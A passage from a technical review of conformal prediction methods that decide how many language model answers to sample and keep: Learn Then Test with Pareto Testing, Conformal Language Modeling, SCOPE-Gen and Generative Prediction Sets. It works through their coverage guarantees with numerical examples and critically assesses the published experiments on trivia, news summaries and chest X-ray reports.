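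With n = 500, alpha = 0.2 and delta = 0.05, the high-probability guarantee allows a setting at most 84 misses, an observed miss rate of 16.8%. The p-value is 0.039 for 84 misses and 0.0504 for 85, just above delta. The marginal rule from the previous section, (misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ alpha, would allow 99 misses, or 19.8%, for the same 20% target. To pass the stricter test even half the time, a setting needs a true miss rate of about 17%. Reaching that rate takes more draws than reaching 20%.

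The margin shrinks as the calibration set grows. With about 2,900 prompts, roughly the number used for testing in the trivia experiment, the limit is about 550 misses, or just under 19%.

### Testing many settings without losing too much

A developer who tests many settings, each at delta = 0.05, will probably accept some unsafe ones by chance. The standard remedy is to control the family-wise error rate, the probability of accepting at least one unsafe setting.

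The simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which divides delta by the number of tests. Ten values for each of the three thresholds make 1,000 settings, so each setting must reach a p-value of at most 0.00005. With n = 500 and alpha = 0.2, that allows only 66 misses, an observed miss rate of 13.2%. The correction is valid but stricter than necessary, because neighbouring settings produce nearly the same sets, so their tests are far from independent.

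Angelopoulos and colleagues recommend fixed-sequence testing when the settings have a natural order. The developer lists the settings from most to least promising, tests them one by one at the full delta, stops at the first failure, and accepts all the settings before it.

This procedure needs no correction for the number of tests. It stops at the first failure, so it can accept an unsafe setting only if the first unsafe setting in the list passes its test, which has probability at most delta. The limit stays at 84 misses no matter how long the list is. But the order greatly affects how useful the procedure is, because a failure near the top keeps it from reaching any good settings further down. The developer also has to choose the order without looking at the data used for the tests.

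With three thresholds there is no obvious order, so Quach and colleagues use a method called Pareto Testing to find one. Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, developed it for choosing how much of a language model to skip in order to save computation. It has two stages, each with its own part of the calibration data:

1. On the first part, estimate the miss rate and the cost of every setting. Drop any setting that another one matches or beats on both counts and beats on at least one. The remaining settings form the Pareto frontier. Sort them from the lowest estimated miss rate to the highest.
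2. On the second part, run fixed-sequence testing in that order.

Suppose the first stage leaves five settings with estimated miss rates of 12%, 15%, 17%, 19% and 23%. On 500 fresh prompts, the first three have 61, 74 and 83 misses and pass. The fourth has 92 and fails, so the procedure stops without testing the fifth. On the frontier, settings with higher miss rates need less computation, so the third probably needs the least of the three that passed.

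Splitting the data leaves fewer prompts for the tests, which makes the limit on misses stricter. If a developer has 500 labelled prompts and uses a third of them for the first stage, 333 are left for the tests. The limit is then 54 misses, or 16.2%, compared with 16.8% for the full 500.

Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues tested their method, Pareto Testing, on BERT, an older language model, with five text classification tasks and 6,480 possible settings. They aimed to minimise computation while keeping the loss of accuracy within a limit. Pareto Testing found settings that used less computation than those found by the other methods with a guarantee, on every task and at every limit they tried. They also tried choosing the setting that used the least computation among those that appeared to meet the limit on the calibration data, but this exceeded the limit more often than the tolerated 10%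 of the time.

Later work tries to make the search more efficient. *Risk-Controlling Model Selection via Guided Bayesian Optimization* (2023) criticizes Pareto Testing for mapping the entire frontier when only a small part near the target is useful. *Adaptive Learn-then-Test* (Zecchin, Park and Simeone, 2025) replaces the fixed p-values with a sequential test that can end early, which reduces the number of testing rounds.

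### Choosing among the settings that pass

The developer can reuse the calibration data to pick any of the accepted settings, for any reason, without losing the guarantee. Choosing a setting after looking at its calibration results normally voids a guarantee, but the family-wise guarantee covers all the accepted settings at once.

Quach and colleagues pick the setting with the lowest average of

0.5 × (number of answers in the set) + 0.5 × (excess draws / total draws).

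Excess draws are those made after the first admissible answer appears. If the first admissible answer is draw 4 and sampling stops at draw 10, six draws are excess and the ratio is 0.6. In the Baghdad example the ratio is zero, because sampling stopped at the right answer.

The ratio measures how late the rule stops after the first admissible answer, not how many model calls it makes in total. If a prompt uses the maximum of 20 draws without producing an admissible answer, the formula counts zero excess, even though such prompts use the most model calls.

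As printed, the formula also gives much more weight to set size. The number of answers can reach 20, while the ratio is always below one, so reducing the average set by one answer counts for more than eliminating every excess draw. A developer who pays per call could use other weights, or minimise the number of draws directly, without losing the coverage guarantee.

### Three experiments

Quach and colleagues tested the method on three tasks whose answers differ greatly in length. The last column gives the approximate numbers of prompts used in each trial to find the frontier, to run the tests and to measure the results.

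| Task | Model | Admissible if | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | LLaMA-13B, given 32 worked examples | Exact match with a reference answer | 1,500 / 2,900 / 10,300 |
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | T5-XL, about 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned | Word overlap of at least 0.35 with a human summary | 700 / 1,500 / 5,200 |
| Chest X-ray reports (MIMIC-CXR) | An image encoder with GPT2-small, fine-tuned | All 14 diagnostic labels match the radiologist's report | 1,600 / 3,100 / 11,000 |

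They ran 100 trials per task, each with a new random split of the prompts, and kept delta at 0.05 while varying alpha.

The average miss rate never exceeded the target, alpha, on any task or with any score. This agrees with the theory but does not test the guarantee directly. The guarantee concerns how often a single calibration set leads to a miss rate above alpha, and an average over 100 trials can stay below alpha even if quite a few of the trials exceed it. The trials also reuse the same pool of prompts, so they are not independent.

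MAX, SUM and FIRST-K+REJECT were only slightly more conservative than necessary, with miss rates just below the target. Plain FIRST-K can't be adjusted as finely because K must be a whole number. In the three-group population of the previous section, two draws miss 34% of prompts and three draws miss 26%, so a developer who would accept 30% has to use three draws for every prompt. A threshold on a continuous score can achieve a miss rate between the two by giving only some prompts a third draw.

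To compare efficiency, Quach and colleagues averaged set size and the excess-draw ratio over the range of targets the method could reach. On trivia questions, MAX and SUM each had an average set size less than half that of FIRST-K. FIRST-K was competitive on the two tasks with longer texts, probably because two long texts are rarely similar enough for one to be discarded as a duplicate.

MAX made clearly fewer excess draws than SUM or FIRST-K. FIRST-K+REJECT produced sets about as small as those of MAX and SUM but didn't match MAX on excess draws. Removing duplicates therefore accounts for much of the reduction in set size, but it saves no model calls because the system has already generated every draw it discards. The savings in calls come from the stopping rule, mostly from MAX.

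It is harder to tell how much sampling this saves in practice. The average over targets combines lenient ones, where there is little to save, with strict ones, which require the most sampling. Since the ratio leaves out prompts that never produce an admissible answer, a lower ratio doesn't translate directly into fewer calls. The models are also old, and newer ones may assign probabilities that track correctness better or worse than LLaMA-13B's did, which would affect how well MAX and SUM work.

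### What the printed examples show

The paper prints the full sets for a few prompts, all produced with SUM. For the X-ray reports alpha was 0.7, so the target was only 30% coverage, and the stopping threshold was 0.00028. (Qualities are tiny for texts of this length.)

For one patient, the first two reports had qualities of about 0.00001 and 0.00002, and neither was admissible. The third had a quality of 0.005, which took the sum of the qualities over the threshold. It placed scarring in the wrong lung but still counted as admissible, because the labelling model used to check admissibility doesn't distinguish left from right. The set therefore counted as covered.

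For a second patient, sampling stopped after five reports, and none of them was admissible. The fourth and fifth had by far the highest quality scores. Quach and colleagues note that both described the enlarged heart and the fluid in the lungs correctly, and attribute their rejection to the "effusion" label. At alpha = 0.7, the guarantee allows sampling to end without an admissible report for up to 70% of patients.

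One of the news examples, an article about boat debris from the 2011 Japanese tsunami, is inconsistent with the stopping rule as described. In the example, sampling stops at draw 19, when the first admissible summary appears. But the listed qualities add up to 1.07 by the seventh draw, and the stated threshold is 1.02, so the rule would have stopped there, before any admissible summary had appeared. The example is therefore not good evidence that SUM keeps sampling long enough on hard prompts.

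### Which targets are attainable

The method is useful only for target miss rates between the miss rate after M draws and the miss rate of a single draw. The coverage ceiling discussed earlier rules out lower targets. If the target is higher, a system can meet it without a stopping rule by always returning the first answer.

In the three-group population, one draw misses 52% of prompts and 20 draws miss 7%, so targets for alpha between 7% and 52% are attainable in principle. Calibration narrows this range. With 500 test prompts, a rule that keeps all 20 draws would miss about 35, and the binomial test accepts that many misses only if alpha is at least about 9.2%. Raising M would extend the range but also increase the maximum number of calls per prompt. Quach and colleagues recommend choosing M on separate development data, taking that maximum into account.

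Stricter targets need a larger calibration set even if the model never fails. With no misses, the p-value is (1 - alpha)^n, so at delta = 0.05 a 95% coverage target requires at least 59 test prompts and a 99% target at least 299. The corresponding minimums for the marginal guarantee are 19 and 99.

If no setting passes, the method returns no thresholds, which means it abstains on the whole task before the system receives any new prompts. The developer can then accept a higher alpha, raise M, collect more calibration data or find a better model. A classifier could fall back on returning every label, but sampled text has no equivalent, because returning all 20 draws is one of the options that failed.

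Calibration can also take a lot of work. To evaluate every setting, the developer needs to know which of the 20 draws for each calibration prompt are admissible. In the trivia experiment, each trial used about 4,400 prompts to find the frontier and run the tests, which required up to 88,000 checks. Exact matching can do these with very little computation, but that many checks would be impractical if radiologists had to do them. Reducing the number of checks is the main aim of the method that Kladny and colleagues proposed the following year.

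### A separate guarantee for sentences

Even when a set of long reports contains a good one, the reader doesn't know which statements to trust. Quach and colleagues add a second procedure that splits the answers into sentences and highlights those with a high confidence score. They calibrate its threshold with Learn Then Test too. With probability at least 1 - delta over calibration sets, the highlighted sentences are all correct for at least a chosen share of prompts. Both guarantees hold together with probability at least 1 - 2 × delta, or 90% when delta is 0.05.

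Conformal Language Modeling calibrates the sentence threshold on all 20 draws for each prompt, even though the final set is usually smaller. If no highlighted sentence in the 20 draws is wrong, none in a smaller set taken from them can be wrong, so the threshold remains valid no matter when sampling stops. A separate classifier scored sentences better than the language model's own probabilities did, because the model computes each sentence's probability given the preceding text, and an earlier mistake can lower the probability of a correct sentence.

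For some prompts the procedure highlights nothing, which satisfies the guarantee trivially. Correctness is again judged by word overlap, and this time a sentence needs an overlap of at least 0.4 with some sentence in the human reference. "There is a pleural effusion" and "There is no pleural effusion" have an overlap of 0.8, so the test would accept a sentence that reports the opposite of what the radiologist found.

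## SCOPE-Gen: fewer correctness checks during calibration

Calibrating Conformal Language Modeling on 600 chest X-rays, with 20 draws each, requires judging 12,000 reports. A radiologist who spent two minutes on each would need 400 hours. Kladny and colleagues designed SCOPE-Gen (Sequential Conformal Prediction for Generative Models) to reduce this work. They call the goal "sample efficiency", but the reduction they measure is in how many answers someone has to check during calibration. They don't report the number of model calls for a new prompt.

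### Drawing first, filtering afterwards

Conformal Language Modeling filters answers as they arrive, so the filters affect when sampling stops. SCOPE-Gen finishes sampling before it filters anything. For a new prompt it works as follows:

1. Draw answers and update a score after each one, until the score exceeds the first threshold. Keep every draw except the one that took the score over the threshold.
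2. Filter for diversity. Start with a random answer from step 1 and repeatedly add the one that differs most from those already chosen. Stop when even that answer is too similar to one of them.
3. Filter for quality. Go through the remaining answers from best to worst and stop when the quality falls below a floor.

In the earlier question about Baghdad's river, the draws were Euphrates, Nile, Euphrates again, Karun and Tigris. If step 1 keeps all five, the diversity filter removes the repeated Euphrates and the quality filter removes Nile. The final set is the same as before, but a looser similarity limit can no longer end sampling before Tigris appears.

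The score in step 1 can be the number of draws, or the sum or maximum of their qualities. SCOPE-Gen has no cap on draws for new prompts, so the sum and maximum scores also include a penalty that grows with each draw. Long texts have tiny qualities, so sampling could continue for a very long time without the penalty. For such texts, the penalty largely determines when sampling stops, and the number of draws hardly depends on the prompt. In a test of the drawing stage alone on X-ray reports, with alpha = 0.35, sets averaged 3.98 reports with the sum score and 4.00 with the number of draws as the score.

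### Dividing the tolerated misses

The final set contains an admissible answer only if the model draws one and both filters keep one. Coverage is therefore a product of three probabilities:

P(the draws include an admissible answer)
× P(the diversity filter keeps one, given that the draws include one)
× P(the quality filter keeps one, given that the diversity filter kept one).

Once the earlier thresholds are fixed, each factor depends on a single threshold, and loosening that threshold can only keep more answers. Ordinary split conformal prediction can therefore calibrate the stages one at a time. Each stage needs its own part of the calibration data. Its bound then holds whatever the earlier thresholds turned out to be, so the three bounds multiply. If the stages may miss with probabilities a0, a1 and a2, the overall miss rate is at most

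1 - (1 - a0)(1 - a1)(1 - a2).

For alpha = 0.3, dividing the error equally gives each stage an allowed error rate of 1 - 0.7^(1/3), or about 11.2%, so the drawing stage has to reach 88.8% coverage instead of 70%. In the earlier population of easy, medium and hard prompts, a fixed count needs 3 draws per prompt to reach 70% and 11 to reach 88.8%. Using the filters would therefore require eight extra draws per prompt, many of which the filters would then remove.

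Kladny and colleagues mention equal division as the simplest choice, but in their reported experiments they gave most of the error to the drawing stage. With two filters, their formula allows the drawing stage to miss 24.8% and each filter 3.5%. The drawing stage then needs 75.2% coverage, which takes 4 draws in the same population, but the filters must be more cautious about removing answers.

Splitting the data has a cost too. If a developer divides 600 calibration prompts equally, the drawing stage gets 200. Its threshold is finite only if at most 48 of them, or 24%, have no admissible answer within the calibration cap. Without filters, the developer could use all 600 prompts and the full 30% error, and the limit would be 179 prompts, or 29.8%. Suppose 22% of prompts yield nothing admissible in 20 draws. About one calibration in five would then fail with the filters, and almost none without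 them. (With an equal division of the error, nearly all would fail.)

### Why checking can stop at the first admissible answer

To calibrate the drawing stage, the developer needs only the score at which each prompt's first admissible answer appeared, so nobody has to check later answers.

In the three-group population, with a cap of 20, SCOPE-Gen takes 4.0 checks per prompt on average. Raising the cap to 40 would add only 1.1 checks to that average, because only prompts whose first 20 answers all fail need more. Conformal Language Modeling would need up to 20 more checks for every prompt. It can't stop at the first admissible answer because some of the settings it tests would discard that answer, and coverage would then depend on the later ones.

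Prompts that reach the cap without an admissible answer get an infinite score, as in the fixed-count method of Su and colleagues. If too many prompts get an infinite score, SCOPE-Gen rejects the calibration.

Each filter also needs only one score per prompt. For each prompt in a filter's part of the data, the developer runs the stages already calibrated, sorts the surviving answers in the order the filter would keep them, and checks them until one is admissible. If none is, the prompt produces no score and is excluded. Excluding failed prompts in the fixed-count methods restricted the guarantee to prompts on which sampling succeeds. The exclusion is valid here because a filter's factor concerns only prompts that still have an admissible answer, and the error allowed to earlier stages covers the others.

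SCOPE-Gen's calibration also takes less computation. A fourth threshold with ten candidate values would increase the number of settings in Conformal Language Modeling from 1,000 to 10,000. SCOPE-Gen computes one ranked threshold per stage, so a fourth stage adds only one more. Its calibration computation therefore grows linearly with the number of thresholds instead of exponentially.

### Putting the two guarantees on one scale

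SCOPE-Gen gives a marginal guarantee, while Conformal Language Modeling gives a high-probability one. To compare them, Kladny and colleagues convert the second into the first. Suppose coverage is at least 1 - a for all but a share delta of calibration sets. Even if coverage were zero for the unlucky sets, the average would be at least (1 - a)(1 - delta), so the marginal miss rate is at most

alpha = a + delta - a × delta.

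For alpha = 0.3 and delta = 0.03, this gives a = 0.278. Kladny and colleagues tried ten values of delta between 0.02 and 0.06 and used the one with the least excess coverage in each experiment. This choice favours the older method, since a developer would need separate data to make it.

The conversion puts the older method at a disadvantage. It assumes that an unlucky calibration set gives zero coverage, when coverage is usually only slightly below 1 - a. The older method therefore has more average coverage than the comparison requires, which probably explains some of its larger set size. Unlike SCOPE-Gen, the older method also limits the risk of an unlucky calibration set.

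A developer can detect an unlucky calibration by measuring coverage afterwards on held-out labelled prompts, as Kladny and colleagues recommend, though these prompts also need correctness checks. They did this for single calibrations on trivia questions with a 70% target, using 300 held-out prompts each time. Coverage was 86% after calibrating on 300 prompts, 77% after 600 and 69% after 1,200, with a standard error of two to three percentage points.

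### Measured savings

The main experiments reused the three tasks of Quach and colleagues. Llama 2 7B answered the trivia questions, and the test for X-ray reports was more lenient because only about 30% of reports had matched the radiologist's on all 14 labels. The new test accepted any report with an F1 score above 0.6 for agreement on the labels. In a fourth task, a generative model had to restore one atom removed from a drug-like molecule.

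Kladny and colleagues ran 300 repetitions, each with alpha = 0.3, the sum score and 600 calibration prompts. During calibration, they capped the number of draws at 20, or 40 for molecules. Each cell lists the figure for Conformal Language Modeling first, then the one for SCOPE-Gen.

| Task | Checks per calibration prompt | Answers per set | Calibration time (seconds) | Rejected calibrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
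| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 6.6 / 2.9 | 2.0 / 1.2 | 2.7 / 0.03 | 0% / 0% |
| X-ray reports (MIMIC-CXR) | 20 / 4.2 | 14.4 / 7.4 | 114 / 0.07 | 24.0% / 20.3% |
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | 20 / 3.5 | 6.7 / 3.7 | 106 / 0.06 | 2.3% / 5.7% |
| Molecules | 19.3 / 8.6 | 17.4 / 9.4 | 15.9 / 0.09 | 9.7% / 9.7% |

On X-ray reports, SCOPE-Gen needed 79% fewer checks than the older method. For 600 prompts, that means about 2,500 checks instead of 12,000. At two minutes per check, the work would take 84 hours instead of 400. On trivia questions, the older method needed far fewer than 20 checks per question, probably because short answers often repeat and each distinct answer needs only one check.

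The calibration times differ greatly, but the two minutes of computation saved are trivial next to hundreds of hours of expert work. The times appear to exclude both sampling and checking, because the code that Kladny published on GitHub (rudolfwilliam, *Sequential Conformal Admissibility Control for Generative Models (SCOPE-Gen)*) loads stored quality scores, similarities and admissibility labels.

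SCOPE-Gen's advantage in set size depends on the score. With the maximum score, the older method produced smaller sets on news summaries (2.8 answers against 3.9) and molecules (2.3 against 9.7). SCOPE-Gen still needed less than half as many correctness checks on both tasks.

SCOPE-Gen had more rejected calibrations on news summaries, where a 70% target was already near the coverage ceiling. The drawing stage alone had no rejected calibrations, and its sets were slightly smaller than those of the full method (3.3 answers versus 3.7). Kladny and colleagues suggest that it benefits from more data to set its threshold. However, it needed 5.5 checks per prompt, compared with 3.5 for the full method. The filters reduce checking because the prompts used to calibrate them require checks only on the answers that earlier stages kept, not on up to 20 draws. On trivia questions, the filter was clearly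 worthwhile, reducing the average set from 2.05 answers to 1.20.

Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conf-Gen*, argue that calibrating each threshold separately is too conservative and makes sets needlessly large. Their method uses a single threshold, sampling until one answer's quality exceeds it and then removing duplicates. On trivia questions with LLaMA-13B, this gave smaller sets than Conformal Language Modeling for most targets, with fewer model calls. The comparison did not include SCOPE-Gen, although the criticism fits SCOPE-Gen better, because Conformal Language Modeling tests its thresholds jointly.

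### Why a lower cap does not give the same saving

A developer could reduce the older method's checks by lowering its cap. Kladny and colleagues tried a cap of 10. On X-ray reports, this halved the number of checks but raised the share of rejected calibrations from 24% to 82%. The share rose from 2% to 21% on news summaries, and every calibration failed on molecules.

Conformal Language Modeling calibrates a procedure that includes the cap, so the cap must also apply to new prompts. Lowering it lowers the maximum achievable coverage, which may then fall below a 70% target. SCOPE-Gen uses its cap only to limit checking during calibration. Nobody checks the answers to a new prompt, so sampling can continue past the cap if the score is still below the threshold.

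(The set sizes reported for the cap of 10 don't fit this account. The average for X-ray reports was 16.2, which is impossible with only ten draws. The test runs apparently allowed more draws than calibration did.)

Sampling for new prompts has no cap, but the attainable targets are still limited, because the threshold is infinite if too many calibration prompts reach their cap without an admissible answer. With a finite threshold, sampling always stops, because the penalty eventually pushes the score above the threshold. A prompt with unusually low-quality samples may take more than 20 draws, but the experiments don't show how often this happens.

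### How many draws a new prompt takes

Kladny and colleagues report the size of the final set but not the number of draws behind it, so we can only calculate a lower bound on the draws. SCOPE-Gen's average X-ray set held 7.4 reports, and it discarded one more draw at the threshold, so it made at least 8.4 draws per prompt on average, plus any that the filters removed. Conformal Language Modeling produced larger sets and made at least 14.4. SCOPE-Gen may therefore save model calls on this task too, but we can't confirm that from the published figures.

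According to the appendix, the filters waste computation by removing answers the model has already generated, and sampling methods that produce more varied or higher-quality answers could reduce this waste. These methods preserve the guarantee if the developer also uses them during calibration.

A developer can't set the number of calls directly. Noorani and colleagues point out that it changes with the coverage target. In their comparison at a matched budget and a 95% target, 61% of SCOPE-Gen's sets on grade-school mathematics included the uninformative "anything else" option.

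### Calibrating with radiologists

All the 2024 experiments used automatic tests, although the purpose of the method is to save experts' time. In *A Clinical Evaluation of Conformal Prediction for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2026), Kontogeorgis, Krezer and colleagues, including Kladny and Muehlebach, had two radiologists judge generated reports instead. MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, wrote ten reports for each of 97 X-ray studies. A report was admissible if it described every clinically relevant finding correctly, and 39% of the 970 reports did.

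The F1 score used in 2024 to test X-ray reports was not positively associated with the radiologists' judgements. It compares each generated report with the original hospital report, and the radiologists found 31% of the originals inadmissible too. The earlier coverage results for X-rays may therefore be a poor measure of clinical quality.

Kontogeorgis and colleagues compared Conformal Language Modeling with SCOPE-Gen's drawing stage alone. For each of 100 random splits, they calibrated on 77 studies and tested on 20. At alpha = 0.3, the drawing stage produced a valid calibration in all 100 splits with the count score and in 31 with the maximum score. Conformal Language Modeling did so in 6 and 3, respectively. But with the count score, the drawing stage returned 8.6 of the ten reports on average, which would hardly reduce a doctor's reading.

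The gap between 100 and 31 is also odd, because under the published rule a calibration fails when too many prompts have no admissible answer, whichever score the developer uses. Some of the 100 may be cases where the method returned all ten reports. At the easier target of 55% coverage, both scores worked in every split and returned about three reports. The older method returned nearly eight and failed in about half of the splits.

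The radiologists labelled all ten reports for every study so that the methods could be compared on the same data. The expert time SCOPE-Gen would save in practice has therefore not yet been measured.

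## Generative Prediction Sets: predicting the number of draws in advance

Conformal Language Modeling and SCOPE-Gen both estimate how hard a prompt is from the answers as they arrive. Generative Prediction Sets (GPS) instead predicts from the prompt alone how many draws it will need, then requests them all at once. Shahrokhi and colleagues presented the method at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

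### Coverage as a waiting time

Let T be the index of the first draw that produces an admissible answer. The first k draws contain an admissible answer exactly when T ≤ k.

A rule that gives each prompt x its own count k(x) therefore reaches 90% coverage exactly when T ≤ k(x) for 90% of prompts. The range from 1 to k(x) is a one-sided prediction interval for T. The task is to predict an upper bound on a whole number, and the text of the answers no longer matters.

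The standard approach to such problems in conformal regression is to fit any model that predicts an upper bound, use calibration data to measure how far the true values exceed it, and raise the bound enough to cover the required share of cases. With this correction, even a poor model reaches the required coverage, but its bounds are looser.

For a prompt with a known p, the formula from the same section gives the smallest count that covers with probability 1 - alpha:

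quantile = ceil(ln(alpha) / ln(1 - p)).

GPS puts a predicted p into this formula and corrects the result.

*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) applies the same idea in reverse to safety testing, predicting a lower bound on the number of draws before a model produces an unsafe output. It borrows from survival analysis, where a clinical trial may end before some patients die, so researchers know only that those patients lived at least that long. Similarly, when sampling ends without an unsafe output, researchers know only that producing one would take more draws than were made. The method allocates draws across prompts to make the best use of a limited sampling budget. GPS can handle these incomplete counts more simply, because any bound beyond the cap leads to the same outcome.

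### The algorithm

The developer sets alpha and the cap M, and splits the labelled prompts into a training set and a calibration set.

1. For each prompt, draw answers until one is admissible and record the number of draws. If none of the M draws is admissible, record M + 1.
2. On the training set, fit a predictor of p that uses only the prompt.
3. For each calibration prompt, convert the predicted p to a quantile with the formula above.
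4. Subtract the quantile from the recorded waiting time to get the shortfall. Sort the shortfalls and take the one at rank ceil((n+1)(1 - alpha)) as the correction.
5. For a new prompt, predict p, compute the quantile and add the correction. If the result is at most M, make that many draws and return them. Otherwise abstain without drawing anything.

With alpha = 0.1, M = 25 and a correction of 3, three new prompts might come out as follows.

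| Predicted p | Quantile | With correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 5 | 5 draws |
| 0.2 | 11 | 14 | 14 draws |
| 0.05 | 45 | 48 | Abstention |

With these settings, GPS abstains whenever the predicted p is below about 0.099.

A shortfall can be positive or negative. If a calibration prompt has a predicted p of 0.5, its quantile is 4, and a first admissible answer at draw 9 gives a shortfall of 9 - 4 = 5. If the predicted p is 0.2, the quantile is 11, and a first admissible answer at draw 2 gives a shortfall of 2 - 11 = -9. With 99 calibration prompts, the correction is the 90th smallest shortfall, which can be negative if the predictor generally underestimates p.

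Because a failed prompt is recorded as M + 1 instead of infinity, a failure that the predictor anticipated does not count against the error allowance. Suppose two calibration prompts fail on all 25 draws. If the first had a predicted p of 0.7, its shortfall is 26 - 2 = 24, which tends to push the correction up, while a predicted p of 0.05 for the second gives a shortfall of 26 - 45 = -19, which does not. In a fixed-count method with infinite scores, both failures would count in full.

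The guarantee follows from the usual ranking argument. With probability at least 1 - alpha, the new prompt's shortfall is no larger than the correction. In that case, either the corrected count is at most M and the first admissible answer arrives within it, or the count exceeds M and the system abstains. So

P(the set contains an admissible answer, or the system abstains) ≥ 1 - alpha.

This guarantee is marginal and holds no matter how bad the predictor is. As in SCOPE-Gen's drawing stage, calibration only needs to check each prompt's answers up to the first admissible one. However, the training prompts also need draws and checks.

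### What a better predictor buys

If the predictor gives every prompt the same p, GPS becomes a fixed-count method. Suppose the predictor always returns the average p, 0.482, for the earlier population of 60% easy prompts (p = 0.7), 30% medium ones (p = 0.2) and 10% hard ones (p = 0.02). The quantile is 4 and the correction is 8, so every prompt gets 12 draws. If the predictor always returned 0.1 instead, the quantile would be 22 and the correction -10, so every prompt would still get 12 draws.

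The next table compares this case with three more informative predictors, for alpha = 0.1, M = 25 and enough calibration data to make sampling error negligible. The last column gives the share of all prompts for which the user receives an admissible answer.

| Predictor | Draws for easy / medium / hard prompts | Average draws | Abstentions | Admissible answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same p for every prompt | 12 / 12 / 12 | 12 | 0% | 90% |
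| Recognises only the hard prompts | 5 / 5 / abstains | 4.5 | 10% | 80% |
| Knows every p | 2 / 11 / abstains | 4.5 | 10% | 82% |
| Knows every p, but rates half the hard prompts as easy | 3 / 12 / 3 or abstains | 5.55 | 5% | 87% |

Recognising the hardest tenth is enough to bring the average down from 12 draws to 4.5. Telling easy prompts from medium ones adds only two percentage points of real coverage. (GPS tries to give every answered prompt about the same chance of success, which is not necessarily the best use of draws.)

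A fixed count of 5 draws returns an admissible answer for 81% of these prompts. GPS with perfect knowledge of p raises that by only one percentage point and uses half a draw fewer. Nearly all the difference between 12 and 4.5 draws comes from counting abstentions as covered.

In the last row, the hard prompts that look easy almost always miss and use up nearly half of the error allowance, so the other prompts each need one more draw to compensate. If more than 10% of prompts were hopeless but looked as easy as the easiest ones, the correction would reach 24. Even a prompt with a predicted p of 0.7 would then get a count of 26, and GPS would abstain on everything.

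Errors in predicting p do the most damage when p is small, because the quantile rises steeply as p approaches zero. If the predicted p is 0.7 and the true p is 0.6, the method makes two draws, which cover the prompt 84% of the time before any correction. If the predicted p is 0.1 and the true p is 0.05, it makes 22 draws, which cover the prompt only 68% of the time.

Even predictions that are right on average give too few draws. In the earlier half-easy, half-hard mix with an average p of 0.2, the formula's 11 draws covered only about 55% of prompts. The calibrated correction has to add the missing draws, and it adds the same number to every prompt, regardless of how accurate the prediction for that prompt was.

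### All draws at once

Shahrokhi and colleagues stress that GPS needs no iterative sampling for a new prompt. It sets the number of draws before sampling starts, so all the draws can run in parallel. If each draw takes ten seconds, 14 parallel draws take little more than ten seconds, given enough hardware, while a stopping rule that makes 14 draws one after another takes 140 seconds. A developer with a queue of prompts can also calculate the total number of calls before making any of them. GPS doesn't need access to the probabilities the model assigns to its answers.

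The disadvantage is that GPS doesn't adjust the number of draws after seeing the answers. If it assigns five draws to a prompt and the first answer has a very high probability, it still makes the other four. If all five answers contradict each other, which suggests that the prompt is harder than it looked, it still stops at five.

*Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* gives some idea of how much information a predictor loses by using only the question. Over 29 combinations of model and dataset, it compared ways to detect questions for which none of 50 draws matched the reference answer. It measured them by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random failure above a random success, where 0.5 is guessing. A classifier that used only the question scored 0.649, and a detector that also used features of the draws scored 0.780.

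Using the answers does not guarantee a better score. The size of the largest group of agreeing answers, used alone, scored 0.585, below the classifier that never saw an answer. The better detector combined 15 features, including the prediction from the question.

### How much a prompt reveals

GPS accepts any predictor, so its efficiency depends on how well that predictor can predict success from a prompt. Several research groups have tried to predict success from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading the prompt. They train a linear classifier, called a probe, on the activations just before the model writes its first word.

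Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained such probes on trivia questions, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also worked on other sets of factual questions, and predicted success better than the models' own stated confidence did. They did less well on mathematics, with an AUROC of about 0.6 to 0.7 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

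*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) predicted whether a model's first attempt at a program would pass the unit tests. Longer prompts may describe harder tasks, so the researchers removed the part of each activation that a linear function of prompt length could explain. The rest of the activation still predicted success.

GPS needs an estimate of p itself. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict it. They estimated p from 50 draws per problem for the smaller models and 5 for GPT-OSS-20B. They measured the rank correlation between predicted and observed success rates on about 3,000 test problems from school mathematics competitions. A correlation of 1 means a perfect ordering, and 0 means no relation.

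| Model | Activation probe | Word frequencies | Prompt length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low reasoning | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, medium reasoning | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high reasoning | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.19 |

The probe becomes less accurate as the model reasons longer before answering, including when it predicts whether a majority vote over five answers will be correct. On that target, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 at low reasoning to 0.64 at high reasoning, while the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%. A small neural network recovered most of that loss, with an AUROC of 0.76 at high reasoning, but it predicted the success rate much less well than the linear probe.

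One possible reason is that the probes mostly pick up how hard a problem is for people. Lugoloobi and colleagues could predict human difficulty with a correlation of at least 0.83 at every reasoning level. But as a model solves more of the problems people find hard, human difficulty becomes less useful for predicting where the model will fail.

On programming problems, the task was to predict whether at least one of five draws would be correct (T ≤ 5). The AUROC was 0.90 for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, which solved only 15% of problems within five draws, and about 0.7 for GPT-OSS-20B, which solved nearly 80%.

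These results are not encouraging for GPS with current models, which often reason at length. Commercial providers also don't usually expose activations, so a developer would have to rely on the text of the prompt. Word frequencies did clearly worse than probes in every row of the table. But if a strong model has p close to 0 or 1 for most prompts, the predictor mainly has to recognise those near 0, and a rough ordering may be enough for that.

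### Experiments

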